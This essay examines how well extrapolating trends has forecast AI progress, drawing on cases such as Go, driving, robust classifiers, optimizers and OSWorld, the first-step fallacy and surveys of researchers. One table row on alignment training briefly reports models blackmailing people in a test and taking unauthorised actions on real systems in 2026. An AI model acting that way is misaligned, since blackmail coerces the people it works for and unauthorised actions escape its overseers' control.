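| Go: tree search | Handicap against professionals fell from nine stones to four, 2008 to 2012 | Even games by early 2015 (trend); about 2024 (Rémi Coulom) | AlphaGo beat a top player in March 2016 | Trend about a year early; Coulom about eight years late | Method |
| Driving and radiology: neural networks | Computer steered 98% of a trip across the US; image-sorting errors fell from 26% to 3.6% | Autonomous driving between 2005 and 2015; software better than radiologists by 2021 | Public driverless taxis in 2020; radiologists in short supply in 2026 | Too early | Measure |
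| Robust image classifiers: adversarial training | Accuracy under attack rose from 46% to 67%, 2017 to 2021 | 70.4% by June 2022 | 66.6% in June 2022; no new record since 2024 | Too early | Curve and inputs |
| Pretraining loss | Smooth fall across small training runs | GPT-4's final loss; slow progress after GPT-4 (trend) | Very close for GPT-4; loss fell seven times faster from February 2026 | About right for GPT-4; trend years too late | None for GPT-4; probably method in 2026 |
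| New optimizers | Speedups of up to two times in small models | No speedup above 2.7 billion parameters (trend) | Steady 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion with better settings; unmeasured in the largest models | Early claims too high; trend probably too pessimistic | Measure, then method |
| Reasoning models: reinforcement learning | Large gains from small budgets | Possible slowdown from about 2026 | No slowdown by November 2026 | Too pessimistic | Method |
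| Mathematics and computer use | MATH: 5.4% to 6.9% with a larger model. OSWorld: 12% to 44% in 13 months | MATH: 12.7% by June 2022. OSWorld: human score in May 2026 (trend) | MATH: 50.3%. OSWorld: human score in December 2025 | Too late | Method for MATH, curve for OSWorld |
| Alignment training | Blackmail in one test fell from up to 96% of runs to none | No dated forecast | Unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026 | Test score too optimistic | Measure |

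Whether a forecast was too early or too late depended on which assumption failed. Developers work directly on whatever they measure, so a score tends to improve faster than the things it leaves out, and a forecaster who trusts it expects to reach the target too soon. A change of method usually makes the forecast too late, because developers rarely switch to something worse. The trend in Go gave nearly the right date only because progress from tree search slowed and a better method made up the difference.

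### Six conditions

The measure used to extrapolate should match the target. It did in Go, where the target was to beat the best players, but not in radiology, where classifying images was only part of the job. In Fortune (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an objection to language models that he first made in March 2022, that the measures that improve with scale miss the abilities that matter. Mathematics is a counterexample, since AI systems went from the short-answer problems in MATH to Olympiad proofs within a year. A narrow measure is most misleading when the abilities it leaves out improve slowly.

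The curve should also predict points that the forecaster held back. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 did so across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But a successful test supports the curve only for the same training recipe. In reinforcement learning experiments, a change in numerical precision alone raised the fitted performance ceiling.

Progress can reach a target only if its ceiling, the score at which it levels off, is above that target. This was true on OSWorld, but for robust image classifiers the fitted ceiling is slightly below the estimated human score. Forecasters can rarely check this condition early on. Even on OSWorld, a curve that never reached the human score fit the first three scores slightly better than one that did.

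Each increase in compute also costs money. The first tenfold increases in RL compute were cheap, but robust classifiers would need about $10^{30}$ operations to match people. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, July 2025) argues that scaling laws severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so halving it takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. Seven months after Coveney and Succi's paper, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about reliability, but a scaling law for one training recipe doesn't limit later recipes.

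Extrapolating from a gain in small models works only if the gain persists in large ones. The advantage of Transformers over the older LSTM design nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the alignment method that Anthropic's automated researchers developed on a small model made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

The last condition is that no better method arrives before the forecast date. None has yet arrived for robust image classifiers, and the 2024 scaling law still describes the best results. In mathematics, Google's Minerva appeared ten months after the 2021 forecasts and made them useless. This is the only one of the six conditions whose failure brings the target closer.

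### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, gave the best-known argument against extrapolating from early success. The first translation programs solved many problems quickly, and researchers thought a working system was close. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965): the problems already solved were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years without getting high-quality results.

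Bar-Hillel later extended the argument to AI in general. He said that researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to treat the remaining work as a matter of technical skill. He thought the step from nothing to a poor performance was much smaller than the step from there to a good one. Dreyfus reports this in his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and calls the mistake the first-step fallacy.

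Dreyfus had suggested two reasons why progress might stall. Improvement might become harder near a limit, as acceleration does near the speed of light, or the method might be unable to reach the goal at all, like climbing a tree to get to the moon. In his 1972 book, he therefore set a stricter test than Bar-Hillel's. To call something a first step, researchers need a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal.

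The record up to then supported Dreyfus. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner. A computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

Several later cases also fit. Autonomous driving closely matches Bar-Hillel's description, since a good demonstration came decades before a reliable service. Progress on robust image classifiers seems to be approaching a limit. Tree search in Go was at least partly a tree-climbing method, because it still played far below the level of the best players when neural networks took over.

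The Bullshit Machines, a website about language models, accuses their promoters of the first-step fallacy, the assumption that early progress toward a goal will continue until the goal is reached. It lists mathematics among the abilities the promoters expect to keep improving. They were right about mathematics, since reasoning models did improve at competition problems.

The perceptron, an example Dreyfus chose himself, is the most awkward case for him. This simple neural network from the 1950s learned to classify easy patterns but did badly on harder ones, and his 1972 book calls enthusiasm about it a "perfect illustration" of the fallacy. By 1988, Dreyfus thought the field had given up on neural networks too soon. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, points out that the famous proofs of the perceptron's limits covered only networks with one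 layer. AlphaGo, modern image classifiers and language models all use networks with many layers. The perceptron was a first step after all, although the next ones took decades and needed new training methods.

Dreyfus was extrapolating too, from a few years of slow progress. In 1965, he concluded that significant progress on harder kinds of intelligent behaviour would need an entirely different sort of computer, but digital computers turned out to be enough. Seymour Papert, who helped prove the perceptron's limits, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none would.

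Early success is therefore weak evidence that a method will eventually succeed. Suppose every method that eventually succeeds shows an early gain, and so do half of those that fail. An early gain then doubles the odds of success, which raises a 10 percent chance to about 18 percent.

### Trusting the long trend

Some forecasters accept that individual methods stall but expect overall progress to continue, because new methods start producing gains before old ones stop. Suppose each method adds 4 points a year for three years and then stops, and a new one starts every 18 months. Two methods are always active, so the total rises by 8 points a year. If one method arrives a year late, the total still rises by 4 points that year.

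Epoch AI's capabilities index lists nine record-setting models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI between March 2025 and March 2026. The best score rose by 13.9 points, and no single model added more than 2.8. For most of that year, OpenAI's pretraining loss was still on the slow trend line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted for METR. Someone who looked only at pretraining would have predicted a stall, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept the scores rising.

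Someone can doubt the current method and still hold this view. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in Transformer, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't expect larger language models alone to reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the present as a return to research with bigger computers. If that research succeeds, the trend could continue even if LeCun is right about language models.

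Nobody can guarantee when the next method will come, which weakens the argument. Go programs set no new handicap record against professionals between March 2012 and October 2015, when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without any handicap. On CIFAR-10, the standard test for robust image classifiers, nobody has set a new record for more than two years.

Long trends can also underestimate progress. METR's original report put the doubling time of models' time horizons at seven months. It noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on later data. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a 3.5-month one by about 116. Here the few recent points were a better guide than the long trend. In Go, recent data would have been a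 worse guide than the long trend, since in 2014 the latest two years of data showed no progress.

### Tasks that models can't do yet

Forecasters also can't extrapolate a trend for tasks that models can't do at all, because there are no scores. In a March 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil argues that most of the future economic gains from AI will come from such tasks, so forecasters who extrapolate from current abilities will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

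Erdil cites economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent in ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect 20 percent of tasks, and automation is worth its cost for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automating a task cuts its total cost by about 15 percent, which raises its productivity by about 18 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 18 percent gives about 0.8 percent. Erdil considers this reasonable for improved versions of existing language models, but the 20 percent depends on what models could already do. If later models could affect 60 percent of tasks, the same calculation would give about 2.4 percent.

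Erdil also predicted that models would score very badly at first on a good benchmark of remote work. Linear extrapolation might then suggest that they were decades from solving it, a conclusion Erdil called clearly unreasonable. The Remote Labor Index appeared that October, and its best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. This strongly supports Erdil's argument, although one model accounts for about half of the rise.

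For tasks that models can't do, Erdil would start from the human brain. By the age of 30, a person's brain has performed about $10^{24}$ operations. Leading training runs had already passed that, but developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations and that AI developers have used perhaps $10^{30}$, which leaves 15 tenfold increases. If developers are equally likely to find the algorithm during any of these increases, and get through three by 2030, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

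The result depends heavily on assuming that every tenfold increase is equally promising. The brain also shows that a task is possible without showing when a machine will do it. People learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, but after a computer steered a car most of the way across the United States, it took another 25 years for driverless taxis to reach the public.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

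Another way to get a date is to ask researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their subfield has covered. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, put this at 5 to 10 percent over 20 years for research on probability in AI, and began asking other experts about their own subfields. If a field has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and continues at the same pace, the time left is

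$$\frac{T}{f} - T$$

Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, estimated in 2012 that her subfield had come 5 percent of the way to human level in the previous 20 years. At that rate, it would take another 380 years (20/0.05 − 20) and reach human level in 2392.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey of machine learning researchers from 2016. (HLAI stands for human-level AI.)

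| Respondents | Number | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 20 years or more in the field | About 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |

Answers from researchers with longer careers implied later dates, probably in part because much of the progress was recent. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said their subfield was speeding up. Of the people Hanson asked up to December 2014, only one had noticed any acceleration, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). In 2015 and 2016, three of the four who commented on the pace had noticed it.

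Some of the implied dates already look far too late. In 2013, Claire Cardie estimated that language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in 20 years, which implies it would get there in 2093. Language models now match or beat people on most standard language tests. Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Aaron Dollar's 2014 estimate of under 1 percent implies a date after 3990. The median date for the whole 2016 survey hasn't been tested yet, but it is about 30 years later than the dates some forecasters now give for AI that outperforms the best human research teams.

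The calculation goes wrong because it assumes linear progress while the inputs grow exponentially. If the compute available to researchers rose a thousandfold in the 20 years before 2012, continuing at that pace until 2392 would multiply it by about $10^{57}$, which is physically absurd. If ability also grows exponentially, it can reach its target soon after reaching a small fraction of it. An ability that doubles every two years and has reached 5 percent of its target needs only 4.3 more doublings, or less than nine years.

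The time programs take to cross the range of human skill also varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts found that programs took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess and over 30 years at Go. Image classifiers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

### The missing failures

The eight cases can't show how often an early gain leads to success. People write about methods that worked and about bad forecasts by famous people. When a method looks good for six months and then stalls, its developers often move on without publishing anything about the stall.

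Suppose 100 methods show an early gain and 10 of them reach their target. If histories cover nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, they will include nine of each, and the success rate will appear to be 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

Old forecasts are a biased sample too. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some famous quotations are doubtful. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Most experts of the time were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42 percent expected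 them to take more than 50.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored experts' forecasts for a list of AI milestones, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series. Six forecasts were too early and six were too late, mostly by a small margin. This is some evidence that experts aren't consistently too optimistic, but the article doesn't track how promising methods turned out.

Open Philanthropy estimated an 8 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Its method treats each year of research, or each unit of labour or compute, as a trial that could have produced AGI, and lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent, largely because people disagree about which past research goals are comparable to AGI.

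Among the eight cases, the comparison of optimizers comes closest to a fair sample, because it gave ten alternatives to AdamW the same careful tuning. None reached the twofold speedup that some papers had claimed. But all ten were well known enough to be tested. A proper success rate would have to include every method that showed an early gain in a given year, even the forgotten ones.

### Checks for a forecast

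- Write down the target separately from the measure, and list what the measure leaves out.
- If the target is close to 100 percent, count the tenfold reductions in failure that remain instead of the percentage points.
- Hide the latest results, refit the curve and see whether it predicts them. Be wary of going much further beyond the data than the test did.
- Fit several curves, including one with a ceiling below the target, and report the date that each one gives.
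- Work out what the next two tenfold increases in compute would cost and who would pay for them.
- Make sure that the old method had equally careful tuning, and that the gain holds at several model sizes.
- Estimate separately how likely a different method is to reach the target first.
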